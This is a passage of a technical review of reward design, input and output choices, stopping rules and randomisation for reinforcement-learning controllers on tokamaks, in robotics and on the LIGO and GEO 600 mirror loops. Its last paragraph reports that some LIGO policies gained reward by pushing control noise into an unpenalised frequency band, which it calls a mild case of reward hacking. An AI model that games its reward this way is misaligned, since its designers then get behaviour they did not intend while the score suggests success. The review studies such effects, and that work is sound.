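In the holding task, the narrow reward halved the simulated error but raised the real one, which started small and grew during the discharge. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range they had varied in training, and that the strictly trained policy tolerated this less well. One discharge per policy can't confirm that explanation, but it fits the ratios, which jump in both tasks once the reward becomes strict. Improving simulated accuracy by millimetres helps little if the simulator is wrong by more than that, and the team concluded that work on the holding task should now focus on closing the gap between simulator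 and machine.

The snowflake policy did better than its predecessor. It formed two X-points 34 centimetres apart and brought them to the target distance of 6.7 centimetres. But the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, the boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the discharge disrupted 0.58 seconds after the learned policy took over. The errors in the table cover only the time before the disruption. The team reports a 59.7% gain in X-point accuracy, but its average errors of 3.66 and 1.74 centimetres give a gain of 52%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward, because the new policy was also trained with better software, which alone cut the error on the machine by 42% in the holding task.

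### Starting runs closer to the hard part

A reward can also be hard to learn from because the decisive moment comes late in the run. In one TCV task, the policy must stretch the plasma, move it vertically, divert it and finally restore its original shape. During training, the score climbed smoothly to about 80 out of 100 as the policies learned to handle a limited plasma, then stayed there for several days in the standard set-up. During this plateau, the policies produced a round plasma with an X-point that was not on its boundary. Once a policy learned to divert the plasma, the score rose to nearly 100.

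Such plateaus use a lot of computing time because the simulator is slow. Each 0.1-millisecond step takes about 2 seconds to compute, so one run of 10,000 steps takes more than 5 hours, and a policy can try to divert only after completing the earlier part of the run. Running more simulators in parallel (the team used 1,000) brings diminishing returns.

Tracey and colleagues shortened training with episode chunking. They divided the discharge into two or three pieces and let some simulators start at the beginning of a later piece, while a quarter to a half of them usually ran the whole discharge. With three pieces, training reached a score of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40. Someone has to choose where to cut, supply the starting states, and decide how to divide the simulators, which the team treats as a setting to tune for each task. The team computed the starting states with an older design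 code that finds the coil currents for a given plasma shape but leaves out the currents induced in the vessel, so the end of one piece does not match the start of the next. A policy might also have learned to drive the coils too hard, because each piece would end before they were exhausted. The team saw no sign of this in simulation or in a test discharge on TCV, and attributes that to the runs that covered the full discharge.

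Chunking leaves the reward function unchanged. The EAST team hit a similar plateau, with the policy settling on a limited plasma, but they added a bonus to the reward, which changes the objective the policy is trained to optimize.

A warm start, in which training begins from the networks of an earlier task, can also shorten the search. Tracey and colleagues tried this with variations on the same discharge, which has a target plasma current of 150 kiloamperes. With no further training, the old policy scored 98.5 on its own task, 94.7 when the target current rose by 10 kiloamperes and 76.7 when it fell by 50. Moving the target shape down by 2 centimetres lowered the score by about one point. Moving it by 20 centimetres lowered the score to 33.5, because the policy no longer diverted the plasma.

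Further training of the old networks beat training from scratch for every change in current, though by less for the largest change. It was much faster for a shift of 2 centimetres, helped in two of three runs for 10 centimetres, and did harm for 20 centimetres. Some changes therefore require training from scratch, even though each is just a new number in the target list to an operator.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

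*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes reward shaping as modifying the reward to improve learning without altering the optimal policy. Tightening a threshold may change the optimal policy. A stricter term can shift the best compromise between competing terms, and under the 2022 default every policy that stays within half a centimetre is equally good.

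There is a class of changes that does carry a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$ of the system. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the designer then adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that the modified task has exactly the same best policies as the original, whatever the potential.

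A short proof adds up the extra reward over a run of $N$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below one and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. A nearly optimal policy for one reward is also nearly optimal for the other. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the system, any change other than this kind of shaping or rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal.

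The cancellation matters because a bonus for progress is easy to get wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 per position, the move back also loses the 3 points, and each round trip loses 2 points overall. The EAST bonus for a diverted plasma is not potential-based either, which is why it could make a risky transition worth attempting when it otherwise wasn't.

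Shaping that leaves the ranking alone can still help by giving the learner a first guess at the returns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this for learners that keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. Adding the potential-based reward has exactly the same effect as leaving the reward unchanged and adding $\Phi$ to the starting estimates. A good guess reduces the exploration needed, but a bad one can greatly increase it. In tasks where the learner has to reach a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while optimistic ones keep it polynomial if the system is deterministic. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, which nobody knows before training. Large neural networks don't follow the table result exactly,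 but a warm start works on a similar principle, using estimates from an old task as the first guess. The shift of 20 centimetres shows the effect of a bad guess.

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy has a gap when training runs end. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) pointed out that the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains when a run stops at state $s_N$, and that this state depends on the policy. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward favours the state with no reward. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends.

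### Paying a height controller for progress

The EXL-50U height controller shows all of this in one line. Xing and colleagues give the policy a reward equal to the reduction in the height error, $|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$, where $Z_t$ is the plasma's height above the midplane after step $t$. At first sight this only rewards movement: a plasma that sits steadily 4 centimetres too high earns zero at each step, exactly like one that sits on target. Adding and subtracting $\gamma|Z_t|$ splits the reward into two parts:

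$$|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t| = \big(|Z_{t-1}| - \gamma|Z_t|\big) - (1-\gamma)\,|Z_t|$$

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -|Z|$, so by the theorem it does not change which policy is best in a run that never ends. The rest is an ordinary penalty on the height error, so the best policy minimizes the discounted sum of absolute errors. A classical control designer would write down a similar objective, but with squared errors. The reward does not penalize voltage, so the policy's lower voltage use compared with PID was a by-product.

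The potential is also a sensible first guess at the sum of future penalties, which would be exactly $-|Z|$ if the plasma stayed at height $Z$ forever. Training with this reward therefore resembles training with the plain penalty, starting from the estimate that the plasma will stay where it is.

Runs do end here, when the error reaches 5 centimetres or after 500 steps, and Xing and colleagues do not set the potential to zero at that point. Summing the rewards up to the last step $N$ gives

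$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^{t-1}\big(|Z_{t-1}|-|Z_t|\big) = |Z_0| - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^{t-1}|Z_t| - \gamma^N|Z_N|$$

The last term is the leftover that Grześ warned about. In this case it does no damage, because it can be rewritten as

$$\gamma^N|Z_N| = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}|Z_N|$$

which is the penalty for a plasma that stays at height $Z_N$ for ever. Ending a run at the limit thus costs the same as sitting at the limit from then on. (One can also see this directly: a plasma stuck at the limit makes no progress, so it earns zero at every later step, and so does a run that has stopped.) A policy can't gain by crashing early, since any later position inside the limit is better.

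The plain penalty alone, with the same stopping rule, would have created that incentive. With a discount factor of 0.99 and heights in metres, holding the plasma 4 centimetres off target forever incurs a total discounted penalty of 0.04. Driving it into the limit within ten steps incurs at most 0.005, because the penalties then stop. A learner that could not yet centre the plasma would therefore score better by losing it. The progress reward already includes a failure penalty of the right size. With the plain penalty, the designer would have to add one and choose its size, as the TCV team did with its large negative reward.

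The penalty depends on the discount factor, though. At $\gamma = 1$ it disappears and the sum reduces to $|Z_0| - |Z_N|$, so only the height at the last step counts and the plasma may swing freely before that. Xing and colleagues list the network size and training batch size among their key settings, but no value for $\gamma$, although in a reward this short the demand for steady control depends entirely on that value.

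### Fixed rewards on tokamaks, curricula on robots

In 2026 two teams ran policies on real tokamaks using the TCV curve with the good threshold at zero, which removes the flat region that limited the 2022 default. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy for DIII-D with a reward built from two terms, the average distance of eight boundary points from their targets and the distance of the X-point from its own. Both terms have a bad threshold of 8 centimetres, and a smooth minimum combines them. In simulation, on a plasma shape held back from training, the boundary error averaged 2.01 centimetres, which earns 0.65, so greater accuracy could still raise the reward considerably.

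Sorokin and colleagues kept this reward fixed and varied the targets. During training, the target shape switched every quarter of a second to another of 120 shapes from past DIII-D discharges. All of these shapes have a single X-point below the plasma, so the policy had to learn to move an X-point but did not have to discover one, the step that had stalled the TCV runs. Given what happened in the holding task, a fixed reward is a reasonable choice here. The policy later carried out two shape changes on DIII-D itself.

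In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same curve for the plasma current in a controller that also handles the plasma's position. They measured the current and radial position as fractions of their targets, but the height as a distance, because its target is zero and a fraction would be undefined. The policy ran on the machine without further tuning there and sustained discharges of up to 650 milliseconds.

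Rewards that change during training are more common in robotics, where recent work also addresses the weakness that Tracey and colleagues suspected in their schedule. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split a reward into a task part, such as moving an object to its goal, and a behaviour part that discourages jerky or wasteful motion. Behaviour penalties can teach a robot to stand still before it has learned anything useful, so training starts with the task part alone. When an automatic test detects that the task reward has levelled off, the weight of the behaviour part rises from zero to its intended value over a fixed number of steps. The program stores the two parts separately for each step, so it can recompute the total reward for old steps whenever the weights change.

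Freitag and colleagues' curriculum raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% on four simulated manipulation tasks, with a quarter of the weight on behaviour, and from 52.4% to 65.8% on a simulated mobile robot. They used three random seeds and the same curriculum settings throughout, and report that reusing the old data was critical for stable training. The gains were largest where the task was learnable but the penalties hindered exploration.

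A curriculum can also return to an earlier stage. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) trains two robots to lift an object together, carry it to a goal and put it down. Lowering the object conflicts with lifting it, and training on the later stage erodes the earlier skill. The curriculum therefore raises the reward for an earlier stage again, which allowed training to progress.

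These experiments did not test whether such recipes would help on a tokamak. Old scores could at least be recomputed for a controller like TCV's, whose training algorithm reuses stored data. The two EXL-50U controllers use proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from fresh runs and so has no old scores to correct. Its critic would still have to adjust each time the reward changed.

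## What the controller sees, what it may do and when training stops

A trained policy can use only the signals engineers feed it and give only the commands they allow. Engineers choose both before training, along with the rules that end a run early and the disturbances the simulator adds. A good reward does not make up for a mistake in any of these choices.

### Raw sensors or a reconstructed plasma

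The TCV policies receive 92 raw measurements, according to Tracey and colleagues: magnetic flux from 34 wire loops, the local field from 38 probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference between the two ohmic-coil currents, which the network could have computed itself. The policy also receives the targets, including the coordinates of 32 boundary points, but not the errors, so it has to infer from the magnetic signals where the plasma is and how far that is from the target.

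The EAST policy of Adishchev and colleagues receives 109 numbers that already describe the plasma in physical terms:

| Inputs | Count |
|---|---|
| Targets for the centre, eight boundary points, plasma current and density | 20 |
| Plasma current and 13 coil currents, each with its rate of change | 28 |
| Offsets of the eight boundary points from their targets, with rates of change | 32 |
| Wall contact, X-point offsets, magnetic flux, and whether the plasma is diverted | 17 |
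| Internal state, such as temperatures, pressure and electrical resistance | 8 |
| Density offset and gas level | 2 |
| Two estimates of how unstable the plasma's height is | 2 |

Here the designers have done the subtracting and differentiating in advance, so the network starts with something like the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. The simulator supplies all the inputs exactly, which suits a controller meant for planning discharges. On the real machine, a reconstruction code would have to supply many of them while the plasma is running.

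On DIII-D, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) avoided the reconstruction by giving each of their four policies between 69 and 94 magnetic signals, plus coil currents. The 2026 policy of Sorokin and colleagues follows changing targets instead of holding one fixed shape, so 11 of its 146 inputs describe the desired shape. The others are 71 probe signals, 43 flux-loop signals, 20 coil currents and the plasma current.

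Using raw signals saves computation but exposes the policy to sensor errors. In one DIII-D discharge the 2026 policy left the X-point 6.9 centimetres from its target, although the error had been 1.0 and 2.8 centimetres in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the cause was a steady offset in the magnetic readings, which the reconstruction code is calibrated to correct for but the policy is not. In a second discharge the errors were 2.8 and 4.2 centimetres, closer to the simulated ones. DIII-D's classical shape controller, called isoflux, uses the reconstruction and equalises the magnetic flux at chosen boundary points. In three simulated comparisons its average boundary error was 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres, against 3.4 to 4.5 for the learned policy. The team points out that engineers had tuned isoflux for exactly this operating point.

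### Information for the critic only

The critic never runs on the machine, so during training it can receive quantities that no sensor measures. Engineers call this privileged information. In the work of Subbotin and colleagues, the critic has 552 inputs and the policy has 132. The critic's inputs include noise-free sensor values, the exact boundary and X-points, and rates of change. Training with these inputs was about twice as fast as training without them and reached a higher reward.

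Sorokin and colleagues removed the parts of their set-up one at a time and tested each version on 120 plasma shapes in simulation:

| Version | Reward per step | Boundary error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 0.415 | 4.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Critic without privileged information | 0.375 | 4.9 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Policy without the shape-prediction task | 0.414 | 4.8 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Older training algorithm | 0.362 | 4.9 cm | 3.9 cm |

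For the shape-prediction task, the policy network has an extra output that is trained to estimate how far the eight boundary points are from their targets, using correct answers from the simulator. Removing the task left the average reward unchanged, but some test runs then ended early, which raised the standard deviation of run length from 0.7 to 21 steps. The team took the idea from the classical sequence of reconstructing the shape first and controlling it second. No separate reconstruction code runs beside this policy, but its designers trained it to reconstruct the shape itself. On the real machine, the extra output agreed with the standard reconstruction to within 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres.

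In the 2022 TCV controller, the critic's useful advantage over the policy was memory. A critic with memory of past signals clearly outperformed one without, even when the memoryless critic had almost five times as many parameters. The EAST planning controller has no privileged critic and hardly needs one, since its policy already receives the plasma state.

### Training for broken sensors

Magnetic sensors fail, and a policy trained on a full set can misread a dead channel as a real measurement. Sorokin and colleagues therefore masked each of the 114 probes and loops with 30% probability at the start of every training run and kept the mask until the end. A masked channel is set to its long-run average, and the program scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The policy gets no list of the missing sensors.

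The team then tested policies without the 33 of 114 sensors that were out of service at DIII-D. A policy trained with exactly those sensors missing had an average boundary error of 3.4 centimetres. Masking 30% of the sensors during training gave an error of 4.1 centimetres, and masking 10% gave 5.4. Masking half gave 3.9 centimetres, but on some shapes the plasma fell back from the diverted to the limited state. The best masking rate was therefore the one that matched the known failure rate, so the designer has to know roughly how many sensors will be missing, but not which ones.

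The table above seems inconsistent with this result. The team says that it trained the versions in that table without masking and tested them with the same 33 sensors missing. Yet the full set-up reached 4.0 centimetres, as good as the policy trained with 30% masking and better than the one trained with 10%. A policy that had never lost a sensor should have done worse than both. The figures would make more sense if those runs used the fixed set of working sensors throughout. Otherwise, masking helps less than the comparison suggests.

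### An integral term, added by hand

The TCV policy network has no memory. It computes each command from its present inputs, so it can't add up past errors, and the 2022 policies held the plasma current with a lasting offset. A network with memory could learn to accumulate the error, but Tracey and colleagues thought it more likely to overfit to the simulator. They calculated the accumulated error themselves and gave it to the policy as an extra input:

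$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the difference between the measured and target plasma current at step $i$. Tracey and colleagues present this input as a counterpart of the integral term in PID control. They used the average error instead of the sum because it keeps the network's inputs in a manageable range. They trained three policies with the input and three without it to hold a plasma steady in simulation. The input considerably reduced the offset in the current but slightly increased the shape errors.

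The average is weaker than a true integral, as a linear example shows. Suppose the command is $u = k_p e + k_a \bar e$ and holding the target requires a steady command $u^*$. In a PID loop the stored sum can supply $u^*$ while the error is zero. With the average, zero error would make $\bar e$ shrink as time passes, and the command would fade with it. The error settles instead at

$$e = \frac{u^*}{k_p + k_a}$$

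which is smaller than before but not zero. The average also reacts more and more slowly. After one second at TCV's 10 kilohertz, a new error enters it with a weight of one ten-thousandth. A neural network isn't linear, and in discharges of a second or two this may matter little. On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues put a true integral outside the network.

Accumulating the plasma current error was easy because TCV can measure the current directly. Accumulating the shape error in the same way would require the real-time reconstruction that the policy was supposed to replace.

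### A coil current missing from the inputs

Wang and Wang's EAST policy, described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, receives 11 errors every millisecond: eight flux differences along the boundary, two components of the magnetic field at the X-point, and the error in the plasma current. It also receives the previous 20 values of each, for 231 numbers in all. EAST's double-walled vessel delays the effect of the coils by more than 20 milliseconds, so the present errors alone don't show the effects still to come from earlier commands.

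On the machine, this policy took over from a PID controller and quickly reduced the errors. After 2.06 seconds the protection system ended the discharge because the current in one coil had passed 12.5 kiloamperes. The policy's 11 input signals did not include coil currents, and the reward had no term for them either, though it did penalize abrupt changes in voltage. EAST's coils are superconducting, and a constant voltage on such a coil makes its current climb steadily. A policy that keeps applying voltage to correct a small persistent error can therefore drive a coil to its current limit without any change in its inputs. The simulated training runs lasted 2 seconds, which may be why the problem had not appeared earlier. Wang and Wang themselves attributed it to data unlike anything in training.

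They responded by changing the inputs. They doubled the scaling factor for the X-point field, so the policy receives the same error at half the size, and they filtered out the slow part of that signal. One adjusted version ran until the plasma current had decayed to about 75 kiloamperes, when a different coil exceeded its limit. Another completed the whole discharge, but with an X-point field error between 3.5 and 6.5 times that of the first attempt. The filter hides a lasting error from the policy so that the policy stops acting on it, which is the opposite of what the TCV team did with the average error. Wang and Wang call the fix provisional.

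### What the outputs mean

A policy network outputs numbers, and its designers must decide what each one commands. On DIII-D the outputs range from −10 to +10 and go to choppers, fast switches that determine how much of a power supply's voltage reaches a coil. Because that voltage isn't a linear function of the output, Subbotin and colleagues included a model of the choppers in the simulator. Without it, the policy would have learned the response of an idealised supply. Commanding the choppers also ties the policy to the machine's wiring. A patch panel connects the coils to the supplies, and operators sometimes rewire it between discharges. Each of the 2025 policies works with only one arrangement.

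Adishchev and colleagues let their EAST policy command changes in coil current instead of the currents themselves. The supply's voltage and the coil's inductance set the largest change in one millisecond, so the policy can't gain reward from jumps that the hardware can't deliver. The policy also commands changes in the gas supply, which needs at least 60 milliseconds to go from its lowest to its highest level. The team also drives the upper and lower coils in three central pairs symmetrically, which reduces the outputs for the twelve coils to nine and stops the policy from pushing the plasma up or down by unbalancing those pairs.

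A conventional controller holds the EAST plasma's height with a coil inside the vessel, so the policy does not have to learn to prevent the fastest failure. An untrained policy gives almost random commands, which would probably drive an elongated plasma into the wall long before the policy had learned anything about shape. Wang and Wang also left EAST's fast coils to a separate controller.

*Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, describes tests of both arrangements on DIII-D. In the first test, the machine's 20-kilohertz height controller stayed on to help the policy. In the next discharge, the team switched it off one second after the handover. Control did not get worse, so the policy could hold the height on its own at 4 kilohertz.

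For the two-plasma "droplet" experiment on TCV, the policy had no access to a coil that produces fast radial fields. The team considered these fields unnecessary for the droplet plasmas and planned to disconnect the coil during the experiment, so they disabled it in the simulator too. Otherwise the policy might have learned to depend on a coil that did nothing on the real machine.

### Stopping rules

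The EAST planning controller has the most detailed published list of termination conditions. For each condition, the last column gives the lowest score the matching reward term can have before the run ends, calculated from the reward's margins.

| A run ends if | Phase | Lowest score of the matching term |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current is more than 50 kA off target | both | 0.50 |
| Any boundary point is more than 20 cm off target | both | 0.90 |
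| Spread of the central-coil currents grows by more than 9.5 kA | both | 0.47 |
| Half-width of the plasma falls below 20 cm | both | – |
| Edge safety factor falls below 2 | both | – |
| Plasma current falls below 20 kA | limited | – |
| Plasma touches the wall anywhere but on the inner side | limited | – |
| An X-point is more than 20 cm off target | diverted | 0.69 |
| Flux difference between the X-points exceeds 0.1 | diverted | 0.90 |
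| Plasma returns to the wall | diverted | – |

The boundary rule enforces the shape more strongly than the boundary reward does. The shape term can't fall much below 0.9 during a run, but a single point 20 centimetres off ends the run. Every step earns a positive reward, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a run that ends early loses about a hundred steps' worth of reward. Reaching the time limit of 1.2 seconds is not penalised.

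Some rules matter from the first step. The plasma starts with a half-width of 20 centimetres, exactly the minimum allowed, so the run ends at once if the policy lets it shrink. The rule about returning to the wall stops the policy from diverting the plasma briefly, collecting the extra reward and then going back to the easier state. Other rules, such as the one on the safety factor, hardly matter in practice. The safety factor is the number of times a field line circles the long way round the machine for each turn the short way. A value below 2 at the edge usually means a disruption, but it stayed above 5 in the three test runs that the team describes in detail.

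The safety factor at the centre of the plasma settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in those runs. The policy receives this number, but no reward term or stopping rule uses it. Real plasmas tend to have repeated small collapses of the core once the central value drops below 1, so an operator might well have wanted a rule for it. Adishchev and colleagues report no training runs without the stopping rules, so nobody knows how much each rule contributes.

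Runs for the 2025 DIII-D controllers ended when the plasma was more than 16 centimetres from its target. At that distance a reward term is worth less than 0.01, so the rule mainly saves simulator time on runs that have already failed. The 2026 runs could begin far from the target shape, so they ended when the average boundary error had grown by more than 8 centimetres from its starting value.

The TCV team also used reward terms and stopping rules to keep the policy out of regions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, a method they called "learned-region avoidance". They discouraged the policy from entering these regions or ended the run when it did, so that it would not learn to rely on behaviour that might not exist on the real machine. The same method enforced limits on coil currents and the edge safety factor. It also included a reward term that steers coil currents away from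 zero, where TCV's power supplies can stick if the requested voltage is too low. The trained policy learned to request a high voltage and cross zero quickly. Like domain randomisation, the method covers only weaknesses that the engineers already know about.

### Ranges and noise

Engineers also have to decide how widely the simulator's uncertain quantities vary. The TCV team varied the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the safety factor at its centre, within ranges taken from past experiments. The values stayed fixed during a run and the policy did not receive them, so it had to work for every combination. The engineers took the sensor noise and delays from a steady stretch of real discharges. They gave the simulated power supplies a fixed delay and bias, plus an offset that changed from run to run.

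Subbotin and colleagues also set the noise on DIII-D's sensors from measured signals: 0.01 millitesla for the probes, 0.01 milliwebers for the flux loops and 100 amperes for the coil currents. The 2026 controller used the same values, plus a random error of up to 50 volts in the supply voltage.

The plasma itself was harder to vary, and the DIII-D team tried two ways. For an earlier pair of policies, each run started at a random central temperature between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts, roughly 12 to 58 million degrees. The simulator included no external heating, so the plasma cooled during each run. For a later pair, the team multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to 4 and kept them constant throughout the run.

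On the machine, the earlier policies kept errors in shape and position below 2 centimetres at low plasma pressure, but the errors grew as the operators increased the heating. In one strongly heated discharge the policy drove too little current in the coils, and the plasma swelled towards the outer wall. The later policies performed equally well at every heating level the team tried. The most likely reason is how the pressure varied in training, since a plasma at higher pressure shifts outwards and the earlier policies had trained mostly on cooling plasmas. But the experiment can't separate this effect from that of more varied training data. The later pair trained on 2,230 starting states from 14 discharges, while one earlier policy trained on 119 states from 5 discharges and the other on 1,898 from 9.

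## Rewards written in frequencies: the LIGO mirror controller

The tokamak rewards score how far a plasma is from its targets at a given moment. A reward for LIGO's mirrors must also account for frequency, because the harm a tilt does depends on how fast it oscillates. A mirror can sway by tens of billionths of a radian over a second or longer without spoiling a measurement, but at 20 hertz a movement many orders of magnitude smaller spoils it. Buchli and colleagues therefore wrote a reward that scores slow and fast signals separately, and named the method Deep Loop Shaping.

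### Still below 3 hertz, quiet above 10

The laser light couples the tilts of the mirrors at the two ends of an arm. The controller steadies the stiffer of the two resulting motions, specifically the part common to both arms. In the team's model, fitted to measurements, this motion is unstable at about 2.3 hertz, so the controller has to act strongly there as well as at lower frequencies, where it counters ground motion. By 10 hertz its output has to be almost zero, because the tilt sensor's signal is mostly the sensor's own noise.

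In the slides *Deep Loop Shaping*, co-author Andric (2025) puts the required drop at five orders of magnitude over half a decade of frequency, roughly from 3 to 10 hertz. A linear filter whose gain kept falling at that rate would delay the signal by 900 degrees. Confining the fall to a narrow range would delay it less but still add some delay at 2.3 hertz, where the existing loop has only 15 to 20 degrees to spare. LIGO (2025) compares the problem to a waterbed, where pressing down in one place raises the surface in another.

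The tilt limit of 250 billionths of a radian (nanoradians) comes from geometry. A tilting mirror changes the measured arm length only if the laser spot is off the axis on which the mirror turns, so the length error is the spot's offset times the tilt. A tilt error $\Delta\theta$ also moves the spot, by half the arm length $L$ times the angle, which gives $\Delta L = \tfrac{L}{2}(\Delta\theta)^2$. Buchli and colleagues split the tilt error into three parts: a steady offset $\theta_{\text{sys}}$ of about 250 nanoradians that comes from other sensors, the slow error $\theta_{\text{slow}}$ that the controller leaves, and the fast error $\theta_{\text{fast}}$ in the band where astronomers observe. The length error that lands in this band is then

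$$\Delta L_{\text{band}} = L\,(\theta_{\text{sys}} + \theta_{\text{slow}})\,\theta_{\text{fast}}$$

Another control loop removes the slow terms, and the square of the fast error is negligible, so the remaining length error is proportional to the fast error. Once the slow error is smaller than the steady offset, reducing it further barely changes the length error. The steady offset, a flaw elsewhere in the detector, therefore determines how small the slow tilt needs to be.

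### An earlier reward for slow drifts

A learned mirror controller had already run at GEO 600, a smaller detector near Hannover. *First demonstration of neural sensing and control* (Mukund, Lough and colleagues, 2023) describes how it aligned the signal-recycling mirror, which sits at the detector's output and sends light back in to strengthen the signal. The alignment drifts over hours and days, and staff had retuned it about once a week by looking at camera images of the output beam, often judging them from memory. The new controller uses one neural network to estimate the tilts from the camera images and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, to correct the mirror's two angles.

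Its reward is the third part of this table minus the first two:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cost | Squared distance from the target alignment, plus the squared change in the command since the last step, weighted by matrices Q and R |
| Penalty | Squared amount by which the alignment, or the speed of the command, passes a set limit |
| Boost | A bonus at each step with an error below 0.02, and a further bonus below 0.005 |

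LQR minimises the same cost. Mukund and colleagues added the other parts because a smooth cost alone can leave training stuck at a mediocre solution. However, sudden bonuses and penalties can also disturb convergence. They call writing a suitable reward the most critical task in this kind of training.

In simulation, a tuned PID controller earned 95% of the best average reward. A single policy of average quality earned 80%, and only an ensemble of the best policies from many training runs reached the best average. On the GEO 600 detector, the team compared stretches of about half an hour under the ensemble with stretches after experienced staff had tuned the mirror by hand. Under the ensemble, the detector could pick up neutron-star mergers from further away. The team didn't run PID with the same camera-based sensing in that comparison, so the gain may come as much from the new sensor as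 from the learned control.

Such a reward penalizes fast commands more than slow ones of the same size, because fast commands change more from step to step. But the penalty rises only gradually with frequency, so it cannot nearly eliminate commands at 10 hertz while leaving the controller free to act at 3 hertz. This kind of reward is enough for a mirror that only drifts slowly, but not for LIGO's.

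### Filter, score, multiply

The LIGO reward code runs two signals through digital filters 256 times per second. A low-pass filter keeps the part of the tilt error below about 3 hertz, and band-pass filters pick out the higher frequencies of the controller's command. Between 10 and 30 hertz, sensor noise hides the mirror's tilt, so the reward penalises the command instead. The command is a good substitute because it causes most of the control noise on the mirror in this band.

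The command is far stronger below 3 hertz than in the observation band. If a little of that low-frequency signal leaked through the band-pass filters, the reward would penalize the action that keeps the mirror stable. The team therefore specifies filters that weaken signals outside their band by at least 120 decibels, a factor of a million in amplitude.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then turns the size $v$ of each filter's output into a score between 0 and 1. In terms of a good threshold $g$ and a bad threshold $b$, it amounts to

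$$c(v) = \frac{1}{1 + 19^{(2v-g-b)/(b-g)}}$$

An output at the good threshold scores 0.95, and one at the bad threshold scores 0.05. The reward for each step is the product of the scores, which Buchli and colleagues describe as a soft version of a logical AND. Even an output of zero scores slightly less than 1, so with the December 2024 thresholds a flawless controller would get about 0.84 per step.

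The team ran its best policy at Livingston on 5 December 2024. These were its main settings, with tilt and commands measured in counts, the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system:

| Setting | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt error filter | Passes below 3 Hz, blocks above 8 Hz | Physics: the ground motion and the instability lie below about 3 Hz |
| Tilt error thresholds | Good 20, bad 300 | Judgement: they lie on either side of the specified limit, which is 100 counts |
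| Lower observation filter | Passes 8–20 Hz, blocks below 5 and above 35 Hz | Specification: 10–30 Hz, widened at the bottom |
| Lower observation thresholds | Good 0.1, bad 2.5 | Judgement |
| Upper observation filter | Passes 20–30 Hz, blocks below 5 and above 45 Hz | Specification |
| Upper observation thresholds | Good 0.01, bad 1 | Physics for the direction, judgement for the values |
| High-frequency filter | Passes 30–130 Hz, blocks below 15 and above 150 Hz | Trial |
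| High-frequency thresholds | Good 0.5, bad 100 | Trial, deliberately loose |
| Input history | 256 readings | Trial |
| Command limit | 2,700 from the policy, 3,000 in the simulator | 3,000 matches a design goal of the existing controller |

One count on the tilt sensor is about 2.5 nanoradians, so the limit of 250 nanoradians is 100 counts. The team split the observation band in two because the machine's natural response falls with the fourth power of frequency. The response drops by a factor of about 14 between the middles of the two bands. The good thresholds differ by a factor of 10 and the bad ones by a factor of 2.5, so the physics explains at most the rough size of these differences. Buchli and colleagues derive the specification in detail, but not the thresholds.

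The simulated ground noise varies from run to run between one and five times its nominal strength, and the tilt thresholds scale with it. Without this scaling, a policy would score badly in a noisy run however well it controlled the mirror.

Buchli said in Physics World's *LIGO could observe intermediate-mass black holes using artificial intelligence* (2025) that the method needs less deep expertise in control engineering. That may be true for someone who reuses this reward on a similar loop, but writing the reward meant specifying corner frequencies, stop bands and roll-off rates, which are standard concepts in loop shaping.

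### Noise that moved to higher frequencies

Policies trained with scores for only the tilt error and the observation band did very well on both. But some of them put extra energy into their commands above the observation band, which no reward term penalised. Suppressing noise in one band tends to raise it in another, so these policies may even have gained reward by letting noise grow above the observation band. That would be a mild case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend.

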